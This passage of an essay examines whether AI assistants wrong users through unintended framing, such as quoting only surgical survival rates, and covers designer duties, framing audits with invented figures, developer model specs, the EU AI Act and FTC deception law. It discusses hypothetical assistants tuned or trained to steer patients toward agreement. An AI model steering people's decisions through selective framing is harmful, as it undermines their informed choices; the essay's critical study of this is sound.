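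Some of Gibert's examples suggest that unintended influence infringes none of the user's rights. *Manipulation in Work and Play* (Parmer, 2024) describes Gibert's case of a saleswoman who shows a customer the suits first so that the sweaters and ties will seem cheap by comparison. The saleswoman deliberately uses a well-known bias, and Gibert thinks the customer has no complaint. If Gibert is right, it is hard to see how an accidental frame could wrong anyone merely by being a frame.

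Parmer replies that tactics like this are more controversial than Gibert allows, and that even if they are permissible, a convention may explain why. The rules of boxing allow boxers to knock each other out, but that doesn't show that knocking people out is generally fine. Similarly, customers may accept some salesmanship by going shopping. A patient who asks for information about an operation hasn't agreed to any such convention, so a convention that permits the saleswoman's tactics wouldn't permit the hospital chain's in version C.

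Another example is closer to the surgery case because the misleading statement is true. Molly and Sue both like Tom, who isn't tall. Molly truthfully tells Tom that Sue has only ever dated tall men, hoping he will wrongly conclude that Sue isn't interested. Gibert says that Molly infringes Tom's right not to be misled. Suppose a friend who knows nothing about anyone's feelings mentions the same fact in passing. Tom draws the same false conclusion, but the friend doesn't seem to have wronged him. So this right apparently protects people only from those who mislead them on purpose, or perhaps carelessly. It would cover version C, might cover version B, and would cover version A only if the designer had been careless.

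Patients may also have a right to adequate information before anyone operates on them. This right doesn't depend on intentions. If a nurse reads out the wrong patient's risks by mistake, the consent that follows is defective. But patients hold this right against the people who will perform the operation, and a surgeon who explains both figures properly may satisfy it whatever the assistant said. To hold the assistant's designer to the same standard, we would need a reason to think that advisers owe adequate information too.

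Parmer objects that Gibert assumes a right against being misled without a theory of which rights exist. The objection applies here too, because anyone who wants a particular verdict on version A can propose a right that supports it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, we therefore need independent reason to believe in the rights we rely on. Patients' right to adequate information from surgeons easily meets this requirement. For an AI assistant, the reason would have to come from the advisory relationship Greenspan describes or from a duty of care like the one a pharmacist owes customers.

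### Does it matter what the designer meant?

Versions B and C give patients the same sentence, but if intention decided whether an act was permissible, C could be wrong and B permissible. Judith Jarvis Thomson has given influential reasons to doubt that intention decides this, and T. M. Scanlon discusses them in Scanlon and Dancy's *Intention and Permissibility* (2000).

Thomson imagines a dying patient in great pain. The only drug that will relieve the pain will also kill the patient, who wants to take it. One doctor might intend the death as the means of ending the pain, while another intends only the relief and accepts the death as a side effect. Thomson finds it absurd that giving the drug could be permissible for one doctor and not for the other. Even a doctor who hates the patient and looks forward to the death may give the drug. That doctor has a serious moral fault, but the patient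 shouldn't have to wait for a doctor with better intentions.

Scanlon adds an example in which a commander asks the prime minister whether it would be permissible to bomb a munitions factory, knowing that the raid will kill civilians and probably weaken support for the war. It would be strange for the prime minister to answer that this depends on which of these effects the commander intends, because the question is about the raid.

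By this reasoning, the three versions of the surgery case should be judged alike, because the designer's intentions don't affect whether "90% of patients survive" is an acceptable answer. This is weaker support for "yes" than it may seem, since the same argument could be used to excuse version C as easily as to condemn version A. We still need to know whether the answer itself is good enough.

Scanlon suggests approaching that question through the two uses of moral principles, which are to guide people who are deciding what to do and to appraise them afterwards. A principle that guides a designer specifies which facts should count as reasons. The fact that a wording tilts patients' decisions is surely a reason against it when a more balanced wording is available. The designer in version C treats the tilt as a reason in favour, and the designer in version B notices it but doesn't treat it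 as a good enough reason to change anything. The designer in version A doesn't know about the tilt, so the only principle that could have guided them is one about finding out whether a wording tilts decisions.

Scanlon also distinguishes two senses of acting intentionally. In the narrow sense, we intend only what we count as a reason to act, while in the wide sense we do intentionally whatever we realise we are doing. Version B's designer didn't intend the tilt in the narrow sense, but in the wide sense they intentionally kept an assistant that tilts patients' decisions. "We didn't mean to" is therefore a much better defence in version A than in version B.

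Intention may still matter in some cases. Scanlon leaves this open, and he admits he is drawn to the view that it does when he imagines withholding a drug from one patient so that doctors can use the patient's organs to save five others. His own explanation of the case is that saving the five doesn't justify an exception to the duty to give aid. The wrong Renzo describes also seems to require a purpose, since we can't use someone as a means without having an end. And even if a purpose doesn't affect whether an act is permissible, it can affect what the act means to the people involved, which Scanlon (2008) treats separately from permissibility in *Moral Dimensions*. A patient who learns that a hospital chain tuned its assistant has reason to distrust everything else the assistant told them, whereas learning of an unnoticed habit gives them reason to ask for the death rate.

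The table shows whether the designer wrongs the user under each view. Version A is the assistant that copied its wording from medical writing.

| Source of the wrong | A, unforeseen | B, measured and left | C, tuned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Imposing an end (Renzo) | No | No, unless the designer keeps the wording for the tilt | Yes, even if the motive is kind |
| Carelessness | Only if a careful designer would have checked | Yes, if a better wording was available | Yes, and worse than careless |
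| Breaking the terms of advice (Greenspan) | Only if users could expect such checks | Yes, if the designer offers the assistant as an adviser | Yes |
| Infringing another right (Gibert) | Only if advisers owe adequate information or the designer was careless | Probably, if a better wording was available | Yes, if the wording misleads |
| Giving a worse answer than necessary (Scanlon and Thomson) | Depends on whether the designer should have found out | Yes, if a better wording was available | Same as B, with more to blame |

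Version B therefore wrongs users in the most likely case, where a fairer wording exists and taklittle effort to use. Only the view that requires an imposed end implies otherwise, and it was never meant to cover every wrong. Version A wrongs users when the influence is well known and the stakes are high, as they are for surgery, but usually not otherwise. In both versions the designer wrongs users by being careless, not by influencing them, so a careful designer whose assistant still sways some patients hasn't wronged them.

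### Would every speaker wrong every listener?

If careless framing can wrong people, many ordinary remarks may seem to wrong people too. Suppose a neighbour who has never studied framing effects says "nearly everyone comes through that operation fine". The neighbour has framed the risk and could have mentioned the people who die, but it would be absurd to say that the neighbour has wronged anyone.

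Scanlon's test for a principle, whether anyone could reasonably reject it as a guide to conduct, helps to explain why. A principle that required people to keep promises no matter what would be too constraining, but one that let them break promises whenever they liked would defeat the purpose of promising. A principle that required everyone to check their wording for hidden influence before speaking would make conversation unbearable. Greenspan sees nothing wrong with the hints and gentle steering of ordinary talk, provided the listener can easily recognise and resist them. A principle that covered only certain speakers would be much harder to reject. But those speakers must differ from others in a way that matters morally, or the principle will look like an excuse for singling out AI companies.

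**Role** separates the neighbour from the pharmacist, because only the pharmacist invites people to rely on what they say. It doesn't separate an assistant from a surgeon, who has an even clearer duty to inform. This seems right, since a surgeon who knows about framing effects and still quotes only survival rates is failing patients too. But role can't be the whole answer, because a company could try to escape this duty by adding a disclaimer that its assistant doesn't give medical advice. The disclaimer changes what users can expect only if the rest of the product is consistent with it.

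**Scale** matters indirectly, by changing how much care is reasonable. If a sentence doesn't wrong me, it can't start to wrong me because a million strangers also read it. But suppose a proper test of how an assistant describes surgical risk costs $50,000. Spread over a million users, that is five cents each. For a surgeon with 200 patients a year, it would be $250 each. A user can therefore reasonably expect checks that would be unreasonable to demand from a surgeon, so the larger audience strengthens each user's own complaint.

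The difference is wider still because the designer can measure the assistant's influence. A standard test would need only about 50 people in each group to detect an effect as large as the one in the lung cancer experiment, and around 5,000 in each if the effect were a tenth of that size. The surgeon would take 50 years to see those 10,000 patients, while an assistant that answers a million such questions a year would reach that number in four days. The designer of an ordinary chatbot can't see what users go on to decide, so would have to ask them or recruit volunteers for an experiment. But the neighbour and the surgeon realistically have no way to find out, and we don't normally say that people wrong others by failing to know what they couldn't have learned.

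**An available alternative** matters most, because without one there is nothing the speaker should have done instead. A designer who has measured how a wording influences users, but found no better wording, has nothing to correct. An assistant that gives a survival rate can add the mortality rate in a few words, without the awkwardness the neighbour would cause by doing the same.

None of these differences is unique to AI. The author of a leaflet that goes to every surgical patient in a country has the same role, reach and opportunity to test the wording, and owes readers the same care. The differences also don't always support the same duties. A small clinic that runs an assistant for fifty patients could never detect a subtle framing effect in its own data, but it can still give both rates because other people have already done the research. Anyone who advises patients, including the surgeon,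 can therefore be expected to avoid well-known framings, but only those who reach very large numbers of people can owe it to them to look for others.

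## What do designers owe the people their assistants influence?

A duty to "take care" is too vague for designers to act on. We can make it specific by asking what a designer knows or could find out about an influence, which of its causes the designer controls, and how hard those causes would be to change. A lab that trains an assistant can easily discover that it usually quotes survival rates rather than mortality rates, and can then change this. But the lab can't discover why one patient accepted an operation, so it can't have a duty to know.

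### Testing before release

Before releasing an assistant, a lab can run a framing audit, which measures how often the assistant uses each wording and how much the wording changes people's choices.

Imagine a lab that audits how its assistant describes one operation. It gives the assistant a fixed set of facts, including that 90 of every 100 patients survive. It then asks about the operation in four ways, 200 times each, always in a fresh conversation. A sample of past questions tells the lab how often users ask in each way. The results might look like this (all the figures in this audit are invented):

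| How the user asks | Share of users | Survival rate only | Death rate only | Both rates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neutrally | 50% | 70% | 4% | 26% |
| Anxiously | 20% | 85% | 0% | 15% |
| Briskly | 20% | 55% | 10% | 35% |
| By asking how many die | 10% | 10% | 50% | 40% |
| All users | 100% | 64% | 9% | 27% |

Anxious users get the death rate least often, which a lab that tried only neutral questions would miss.

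The lab then recruits 1,500 volunteers who resemble its users and asks them to imagine facing the operation. A third read a reply with only the survival rate, a third read one with only the death rate, and a third read both rates in random order. After they decide, the lab shows everyone both rates, explains how the wording affects people's choices and asks them to decide again.

| Reply | Accept at first | Accept after the explanation | Changed their minds |
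| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Survival rate only | 80% | 62% | 20% |
| Death rate only | 50% | 62% | 14% |
| Both rates, random order | 65% | 62% | 11% |

By combining the two tables, the lab can estimate how many users accept with the assistant as it is:

0.64 × 80 + 0.09 × 50 + 0.27 × 65 ≈ 73 in every 100

If the assistant always gave both rates, 65 would accept. The eight extra acceptances show that the wording matters, but not which wording is better, since those eight users might be right to have the operation. The last column of the second table is more useful for judging which is better. With the present mix of wordings, about 17 users in 100 make a decision they would change once they understood the frame. Always giving both rates would reduce this to 11.

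Before it sees the results, the lab should decide how large a difference would make it act. For an operation that kills one patient in ten, it might sensibly decide to make an easy change of wording if that would spare more than 2 in 100 users from a decision they would take back. In this example the change would spare 6 in 100, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3 to 9, so the lab should make it.

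A lab that wanted to report "no significant difference" could do so by testing too few people. With 50 volunteers in each group instead of 500, the confidence interval for the difference would run from about −4 to 16, which includes zero. To detect a difference of 2 in 100 reliably, the lab would need roughly 2,300 volunteers in each group.

If all three groups had changed their minds equally often, the test would have given the lab no reason to prefer one wording. If the groups had still differed widely after the explanation, the explanation would not have removed the wording's effect, and the last column would have undercounted the people the wording swayed. The lab would then have needed to try a different kind of answer, such as one that starts by asking what matters to the patient.

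Volunteers who imagine an operation may react differently from patients who need one. The audit also covers only one question, and a lab can't run a trial for everything people ask. The lab could start with decisions that are serious or hard to reverse and with framing effects that psychologists have documented, then add a random sample of other topics. Without the random sample, it would probably miss surprises like the magazine offer in BIT's experiment.

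Having software scan replies for manipulative language would be cheaper, but Klenk doubts it can work. "You promised to give it to me!" can be a guilt trip or a fair reminder, and the words alone don't show which. An accurate survival rate can also influence a choice, and its wording gives software even less to detect.

### Training signals and the interface

A lab that finds a slant should look for its source. If the model copied the habit from medical writing, the lab can fine-tune it on answers that give both survival and death rates. The lab can test whether the habit comes from people's ratings, without recruiting anyone, by writing a few hundred pairs of replies that state the same risk as survival and as deaths, then having the reward model score them. If the survival versions score even slightly but consistently higher, that is a warning, because training can amplify the difference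 into a strong habit. The lab could then instruct raters to prefer complete answers, or correct the reward directly.

The lab also controls what it rewards. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains how the company writes and applies the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave. It includes a commitment to optimise replies for the user's benefit, not for revenue or time on the site that doesn't benefit the user. A lab that keeps such a commitment removes one incentive to steer people, though its model may still have habits learned from its training data.

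The deployer, such as a hospital that puts the assistant on its website, usually can't retrain the model but does control the page around it. It could display a fixed panel with both rates next to every answer about an operation, so that patients see the figures most likely to change their decision however the assistant phrases them. The panel would take little effort to add, but it could make answers about the patient's own situation too rigid, so it should add to the conversation instead of replacing it.

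### Monitoring, correction and telling users

An audit goes out of date when the lab updates the model or people start asking different questions. OpenAI acknowledges that real use includes many situations that only appear at scale and that no training process can cover. Counting wordings needs no volunteers, so a lab can repeat it with every update and rerun the experiment on people if the counts change. Monitoring real conversations raises privacy concerns, since patients may not want a company reading their questions about cancer. For this purpose, the lab needs only totals, such as the share of surgery answers that gave both rates.

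Corrections also need testing because they can sway decisions themselves, as the "anchor" warning did in BIT's experiment. A lab might find that an assistant instructed to mention deaths now opens every answer with them.

The designer should also tell users what it has measured, but warnings failed in earlier experiments, which is a reason not to rely on a notice alone. Timing matters more for people who have already had a slanted answer. The designer can't tell which of them the answer swayed, but it may know who asked about an operation last month. A message costs almost nothing to send, and someone whose surgery is three weeks away can still look at the other figure.

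### The autonomous choice architect

Mills and Sætra (2022), in *The autonomous choice architect*, argue that an AI system can do a choice architect's job. They reduce that job to selecting, from a set of possible designs, the one that should work best for an objective somebody has already set. Facebook's news feed, for example, selected around 300 posts a day for each user from about 1,500. An AI system is an autonomous choice architect if it also implements its selection without a person's approval.

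Mills and Sætra's main example is a restaurant that wants to increase its profits. It might print one menu, or use an app that switches to a different menu at 5 p.m. Or it might let a learning system design a menu for each customer from their data. Nobody at the company could then explain why a particular customer sees a particular menu. They think the company is responsible in every case, because the learning system only adds a "veil of complexity" that hides what people did. People still programmed it, decided where to use it, told it what to maximise, chose which parts of the menu it could change and shaped the data it learned from.

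This description fits an assistant that adapts its wording to get agreement better than it fits one that copied a habit. Nobody gave the assistant in version A an objective about surgery, and it doesn't select the survival wording because of its effect on patients, but people did choose its data and where to use it. The restaurant decides which parts of the menu the system may change, whereas an assistant can change every word it writes unless somebody restricts it, for example with the fixed panel of figures. This makes the designer's position more demanding than the restaurant's.

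Mills and Sætra propose four questions that practitioners should ask themselves, as an initial set:

- Could I predict and explain how a randomly chosen person will be nudged?
- Could this person really go their own way if they wanted to?
- What have I decided about them, have I consulted them, and what recourse do they have?
- Do I consider the system's actions my responsibility?

The question about prediction is reasonable if it is about the general tendency. Taken literally, it is too demanding, because even after a thorough audit the lab knows only that about 73 users in 100 will accept, not what a given user will do. The question about going one's own way reflects a worry that a fast, adaptive system can replace each nudge a person resists with another. A patient who asks an ordinary assistant for the death rate will get it and can reconsider, but an assistant that had learned to seek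 agreement might follow the death rate with alarming facts about the untreated disease.

It is difficult to give people recourse against framing. A "report this answer" button doesn't help a patient who can't see anything wrong with the answer, but access to a nurse who will go through both figures does. The last question is the weakest, since a designer can sincerely answer "no". It may make a conscientious designer think, but someone else has to hold other designers to account.

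### If nobody chose the behaviour, who is responsible?

Nobody decided that the assistant in version A should quote survival rates. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that machines like it create a "responsibility gap". As Mills and Sætra present the argument, systems that learn from their own errors are inherently unpredictable, and it seems unfair to hold people responsible for a machine's actions if they can't predict or fully control those actions.

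Mills and Sætra reply that responsibility depends on control, and that whoever sets a system's parameters controls it. But setting the parameters doesn't give someone control over every result. Parents who choose a child's school have a part in everything that happens there, but they don't control which friends the child makes. Similarly, BIT chose and briefed its model, yet the magazine result was close to an accident. Human involvement shows that there are people whose conduct we can examine, but not that they did anything wrong.

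In *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users*, Voinea, Register and colleagues (2026) compare chatbots with novels and video games to work out who is responsible when talking to a chatbot leads someone to harm themselves or others. Unlike a novelist, a chatbot company keeps some control over its product after release and can monitor how people use it. Voinea and colleagues conclude that companies are morally responsible for such harm even though they can't control every output.

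Their argument is about harms that are graver and more visible than framing. A conversation that encourages self-harm would alarm anyone who read it, whereas a thousand readers could each approve an answer that quotes the survival rate. For framing, the ability to monitor has to mean the ability to count wordings and run experiments. With that change the argument still works, and it implies that a company's excuse weakens over time. A company may be blameless at release for a slant that nobody could have predicted, but after a year and several million conversations, its only excuse may be that it never checked for one.

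The argument doesn't work for a lab that publishes a model's weights for anyone to download, because the lab can't alter those copies. Such a lab has more reason to test the model before release, and whoever runs a copy takes on the duties that arise afterward.

Responsibility doesn't shrink as more people share it, which answers another objection, that so many parties are involved that none of them has much. If two lifeguards let a swimmer drown because each expected the other to go in, both have failed completely. Likewise, the lab is still responsible even though the hospital chose to use its model for medical questions, and so is the hospital, even though it didn't train the model. Neither can excuse itself by saying that the user should have asked how many patients die.

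What each party owes depends on what it can find out and change:

| | Can find out | Can change | Owes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lab | How often the model uses each wording | Training data, rewards and usual wording | An audit of common high-stakes questions, corrections, and a warning to deployers about what remains |
| Deployer | What people use the assistant for, and sometimes what they decide | Instructions to the assistant and the page around it | Checks on its own use, and reports to the lab |
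| User | Their own values and circumstances | What they ask | No duty to detect hidden frames |

In the surgery case, the lab doesn't know who has the operation, and the hospital may never have compared wordings. Neither alone can measure the effect on real patients, so they need to share information. A hospital that profits from operations also has a reason not to investigate thoroughly, so an outside evaluator should see the results.

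This table assigns users little responsibility because they know so much less than designers. Mills and Sætra expect some choice architects to argue that a dissatisfied person should have ignored the nudge, but reject that excuse if the person couldn't really escape it. The excuse also fails when an assistant's habit shows up only across many conversations.

### Does measuring the effect turn it into a nudge?

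Once the lab has finished its audit, it knows that 80 people in 100 accept after reading the survival rate and 50 in 100 after reading the death rate. It can no longer choose between the wordings without knowing how its choice will affect people's decisions. This seems similar to version C, where the designer tuned the wording, so a lab might conclude that it was better off not knowing.

But a designer can know about an effect without aiming at it. A lab that gives both rates to reduce the effect would achieve its goal if the effect disappeared. The lab isn't nudging in Hansen's sense either, because it is trying to weaken a bias instead of using it.

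The distinction is harder to maintain if the lab starts aiming for a particular result. In the audit, 62% of volunteers accepted after the explanation, whichever reply they had read first. If the lab treated 62% as the correct rate, it could match it by giving 40% of users only the survival rate and the other 60% only the death rate, because 0.4 × 80 + 0.6 × 50 = 62. But about 16 users in 100 would then make a decision they would take back on reflection, some by accepting and others by declining, compared with 11 if everyone saw both rates.

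OpenAI warns its models against a similar mistake. In a passage quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the company writes that a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" undermines human agency. The model may raise considerations the user has overlooked, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of the user's eventual decision as a decision the user has already made. A lab that picks a one-sided wording because most patients would accept on reflection makes that mistake for many people at once.

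Sometimes every available wording will tilt the decision. The best the lab can do then is choose the wording that the fewest people would regret, publish its reasons and keep looking for a better one. The lab is knowingly influencing people, but it isn't steering them, because it would adopt a less influential wording if it found one.

Measurement carries risks. A company that measures how its assistant's wording affects people's choices can no longer claim ignorance, and critics can quote its results. The results could also be misused, since they would tell a hospital chain which wording sells the most operations. These are good reasons to decide in advance how large an effect would require action, keep the data away from sales staff and let outsiders check what the company does with it. They aren't good reasons to avoid measuring, which would spare the company embarrassment without helping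 patients. Where a framing effect is well known, the stakes are high and the test is affordable, measuring it is part of the care that designers owe.

### What developers' published rules cover

OpenAI updated its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models should be able to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't explicitly address. Anthropic published its current constitution for Claude in January 2026. Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's document as rules of action and Anthropic's as more concerned with character and virtue.

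OpenAI and Anthropic both forbid manipulation, mostly in terms that assume it is deliberate. In its "red-line principles", OpenAI (2025) promises not to allow its models to be used for "targeted or scaled exclusion, manipulation" or for "undermining human autonomy", and Mowshowitz reports that the 2026 update left these principles unchanged. In the October 2025 version of the Spec, OpenAI also told the assistant never to steer users "in pursuit of an agenda of its own", and listed selective emphasis and concealing relevant facts as ways of steering. Anthropic tells Claude not to try to create false impressions, even through true statements, framing or selective emphasis, and not to persuade people by exploiting their psychological weaknesses or biases.

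Version C would break these rules. So would an assistant that adapts its wording to get agreement, if that counts as having an agenda. An assistant that copied the survival wording from medical writing has no agenda and isn't trying to create an impression, so it could follow all of these rules and still sway people's decisions.

The rules on balance don't depend on a purpose, but they are mainly about opinions. Under OpenAI's 2025 text, the assistant should describe significant viewpoints fairly and give each an appropriate amount of attention. A survival rate and a death rate aren't two viewpoints, so an answer that gives only one of them doesn't omit a viewpoint. A fairness rule in the same text comes closer to covering framing. In its example, two students submit identical proofs under the names Mike and Maria, and the assistant should give both the same score. This tests whether an irrelevant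 detail changes the assistant's judgement, and a framing audit applies the same idea to the user's judgement.

The rules on disclosure have a similar gap. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes honesty and transparency in the new Spec as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. Anthropic's rule is that Claude shouldn't influence people in ways it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing. Neither rule helps much with a habit that the model and its makers haven't noticed, because nobody knows there is anything to disclose.

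OpenAI's broader values are more useful here. Newsroom America reports that minimising harm now includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions, and that supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand and choose for themselves. Quoting only survival rates has a foreseeable effect, and giving mortality rates as well helps people understand. But a lab could accept both values without thinking to check how its model words a risk.

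This omission matters because engineers have no clear reason to class a habit like quoting only survival rates as a bug or a feature if no rule mentions it. OpenAI treats it as a "serious bug" when training accidentally teaches a model to behave inconsistently with the Spec, and says that a public target helps people tell bugs from features. OpenAI also tests its models with scenarios meant to cover as many of the Spec's statements as possible. These tests can check whether a reply follows a rule, but showing that a reply changes people's choices without breaking any rule requires an experiment on people.

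Anthropic's emphasis on character may suit habits that nobody foresaw better than rules do, but only when the assistant notices the problem and corrects for it. A conscientious adviser who knew about framing would mention the deaths without a rule requiring it. BIT's assistant, however, pointed out the decoy but didn't correct for it.

A rule would be easy to add to either document. It could tell the assistant to state a risk both ways whenever the figure might change a serious decision, and commit the company to treating a measured tilt as a bug even if every sentence is true. Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) note in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* that little independent guidance exists on writing these documents, so a company that wanted such a rule would probably have to draft it itself.

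## Does the law reach influence that nobody intended?

The law applies to a company even if its published rules leave out framing. The most direct rule is Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, which bans certain uses of AI, beginning with manipulation. A company that breaks the ban risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

### The AI Act's ban, clause by clause

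Article 5(1)(a) sets out the ban on manipulation in one long sentence. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, first published in February 2025, quote it in full and explain each part. An AI system breaks the ban only if it meets every condition. The last column applies the conditions to version A of the surgery case, in which the assistant copied its wording from medical writing.

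| Words of the Act | What they require | Version A |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "placing on the market, the putting into service or the use" | Somebody supplies the system or uses it professionally | Met by the lab and the hospital |
| "subliminal techniques", or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" | The system uses at least one such technique | Doubtful |
| "the objective, or the effect of materially distorting the behaviour" | The technique substantially changes what people do, or aims to | No objective, but possibly the effect |
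| "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision" | People become much less able to weigh the options | Arguable |
| a decision they "would not have otherwise taken" | The technique changes the decision | Met for some patients |
| "causes or is reasonably likely to cause" someone "significant harm" | The changed decision leads to serious harm | Depends on what surgery does for them |

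### "Purposefully", but without intent

The Act seems to require a purpose in one clause but not in the next. The drafting history partly explains this. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the original proposal covered only subliminal techniques. Later amendments added manipulative and deceptive techniques, and extended the ban from systems intended to change behaviour to systems that merely have that effect. In the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the Act's articles, lawmakers again say that either the objective or the effect is enough.

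One way to reconcile the clauses is to require purpose only for the technique and to apply the effect clause to its result. Suppose a company designs a chatbot to sound hurt whenever a user tries to leave, because this keeps people talking. A lonely user then spends their savings on the chatbot, which nobody at the company wanted. The company used the technique on purpose, even though the spending was a side effect. On this reading, version A is legal because nobody chose the survival wording as a technique.

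In its guidelines, the European Commission reads the clause more broadly, saying that the ban also covers systems that manipulate people "without any human intending them to do so". Its examples are a model that learns manipulative techniques from training data full of them (citing Carroll and colleagues) and a model that learns to win human approval by manipulating people. On the Commission's reading, nobody has to intend harm either. But *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* (Pingen, 2025) describes the guidelines as non-binding, so a court could still prefer the narrower reading.

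The Commission makes an exception for manipulative behaviour that is "merely incidental", but doesn't explain how to distinguish incidental behaviour from behaviour the system has learned. Pepp and colleagues' test would help, because it checks whether a behaviour's effect on people partly explains why the system behaves that way. An assistant that adapts its wording to get agreement would fall under the ban if it also met the other conditions, while the copied habit in version A would probably count as incidental.

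The exception also requires the provider (the Act's word for whoever supplies the system) to have taken appropriate steps to prevent any significant harm that is reasonably likely. A lab that has tested its assistant and made it give both rates can plausibly call any remaining tilt incidental, but a lab that never checked for tilt has a much weaker case. In practice, the Commission has made the test depend on care rather than purpose, which is close to the moral view that unintended influence wrongs people when someone was careless.

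Version B, where the designer measured the tilt and left it alone, carries more legal risk. The Commission discusses a similar situation under the Act's separate ban on exploiting people's age, disability or social or economic situation. It says an accidentally biased system doesn't automatically exploit poor people, but its provider should count as exploiting them if it knows that the system unlawfully discriminates against them, knows that serious harm is likely and doesn't correct it. If regulators reasoned the same way about manipulation, lack of intent would not excuse measuring a harmful tilt and ignoring it.

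This could discourage labs from measuring, but the Act exempts research and testing before release. A framing audit with volunteers who imagine an operation should therefore be exempt. The exemption doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions, so a lab that ran version B's split test on actual patients would have to comply with the ban.

A prosecutor could try to avoid the word "purposefully" by arguing that the technique is subliminal, which the Commission treats as a separate category from deceptive. The Commission says people may be unaware of how a subliminal technique affects them, and its examples include "misdirection", which draws attention to one thing so that people miss another. Quoting survival and omitting deaths somewhat resembles this. However, most of the other examples are things like images flashed too fast to see, and the Commission wants the bans read narrowly because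 they carry the Act's highest fines, so an ordinary sentence about survival is unlikely to qualify.

### How much harm is enough?

The European Commission says an informed decision requires people to understand the risks and benefits of each choice and how the system might affect their behaviour. Patients who read only the survival rate don't have that information about the system's effects. Regulators would normally consider an average member of the affected group, and the Commission cites *Compass Banca*, a 2024 judgment in which the EU's Court of Justice accepted that cognitive biases can impair an average consumer's decisions. This makes it harder for a lab to argue that a sensible patient would have worked out the 10% death rate from the 90% survival rate.

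Significant harm is harder to establish. Suppose a million patients ask about an operation and the wording leads an extra eight in every 100 to accept it, as in the invented audit. That is 80,000 more operations. If the alternative is radiation and the outcomes match those in the lung cancer experiment, the wording changes the number of survivors like this:

| Time | Alive after surgery | Alive if they had chosen radiation | Difference |
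| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| During or just after treatment | 72,000 | 80,000 | −8,000 |
| After one year | 54,400 | 61,600 | −7,200 |
| After five years | 27,200 | 17,600 | +9,600 |

The wording hastens thousands of deaths and also leaves more people alive five years later. The early deaths are serious and irreversible, two of the features the Commission looks for. But the Commission also allows benefits to outweigh harms, at least when both affect the same person. In one of its examples, a therapeutic chatbot uses subliminal techniques to get people to stop smoking. The Commission considers this outside the ban because the discomfort is temporary and the health benefits are larger.

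A kind designer in version C could offer the same defence if most patients do need surgery, but on Renzo's view the designer would still have wronged them.

The ban almost certainly doesn't cover overly positive review summaries like those in the TripAdvisor study, however strong their slant, because they usually lead to nothing worse than a disappointing trip, which isn't significant harm under the Act.

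### The American test: would it mislead a reasonable consumer?

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a law against deceptive business practices that is much older than AI. In a policy statement, the FTC (1983) set out three elements of deception:

- A statement, omission or practice is likely to mislead the consumer.
- The consumer is acting reasonably in the circumstances.
- The point is material, which means it is likely to affect what the consumer chooses or does.

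The FTC's test does not require intent, which matters only as evidence. For example, if a seller meant an advertisement to convey something, the FTC presumes that it was reasonable for consumers to understand it that way. The FTC (2016) later restated the test, again without requiring intent.

The survival wording easily meets the materiality test, since it changes what people choose. The FTC also treats claims that significantly involve health as material. The first element is harder to meet, because a patient who reads that 90% survive believes something true. The FTC recognises that true statements can mislead if they create a false impression and omit the fact that would correct it, but it adds that not every helpful fact has to be included.

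A lawyer could argue that the false impression is about advice. If patients take "90% survive" as a recommendation, as Levy thinks they sensibly do, and nobody has judged that surgery is right for them, the assistant has implied something false. Most patients needn't read it that way, because misleading a "significant minority" of reasonable consumers is enough. The FTC would probably want evidence, such as a survey asking readers what they thought the assistant was recommending.

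The law can reach the rosy hotel summary more easily. If the summary makes travellers think that guests were happier than they were, they have a false belief about a fact, and it doesn't matter that nobody planned it. A link to the full reviews might not help, since the FTC has found that accurate text doesn't always correct a misleading headline.

The FTC is more cautious about bringing deception cases over cheap products that people buy often and can easily judge for themselves. It reasons that sellers who want repeat customers have little incentive to mislead them. That makes sense for deliberate deception, but a slant can arise by accident without any incentive, and a seller who hasn't noticed it has no reason to remove it.

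FTC chair Andrew Ferguson has insisted that existing law applies to AI. According to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC*, he told an audience in September 2026 that when a tool does what someone tells it to do, nobody asks what to do about the tool. Nobody told the assistant in version A to favour surgery, but the 1983 test doesn't require that anyone did. Zweifel-Keegan also reports law professor Paul Ohm's testimony that hacking law, by contrast, is badly suited to autonomous agents, partly because the main federal statute requires a person to act intentionally.

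A lab might also worry that correcting a slant counts as tampering. According to Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*, the FTC has proposed a policy under which companies risk deceiving consumers if they "alter or steer" outputs to comply with state AI laws. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, wants the FTC to withdraw the proposal. Noble and Tsukayama (2026), in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, argue that the government shouldn't make itself the arbiter of truth. Even if the FTC adopts the policy, adding an accurate death rate would be hard to call deceptive.

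### European consumer law and the Digital Fairness Act

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive resembles the American test. The European Commission explains that a practice can breach the directive if it is likely to change an average consumer's decision, even without proof that it changed one, and that accurate information can mislead because of how a business presents it. Unlike the AI Act, the directive has no threshold of significant harm. It could therefore apply to a rosy summary on a booking site and to a hospital chain that sells operations through an assistant. It fits less well when an assistant gives medical information and its maker has nothing to do with the operation.

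Article 25 of the Digital Services Act, another EU law, bans interfaces that deceive or manipulate people. But it applies only to online platforms and leaves out practices that the directive or data protection law already covers (*The Digital Fairness Act*, EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, 2026). An assistant on a hospital's own website would normally fall outside Article 25.

The Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026 to close such gaps. It would replace the directive and extend the ban on manipulative interfaces to every business that deals with consumers online. Article 10 would cover interfaces "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" or otherwise likely to distort their economic behaviour. This is a test of likely effects with no mention of purpose, so it could in principle cover a slant that nobody planned.

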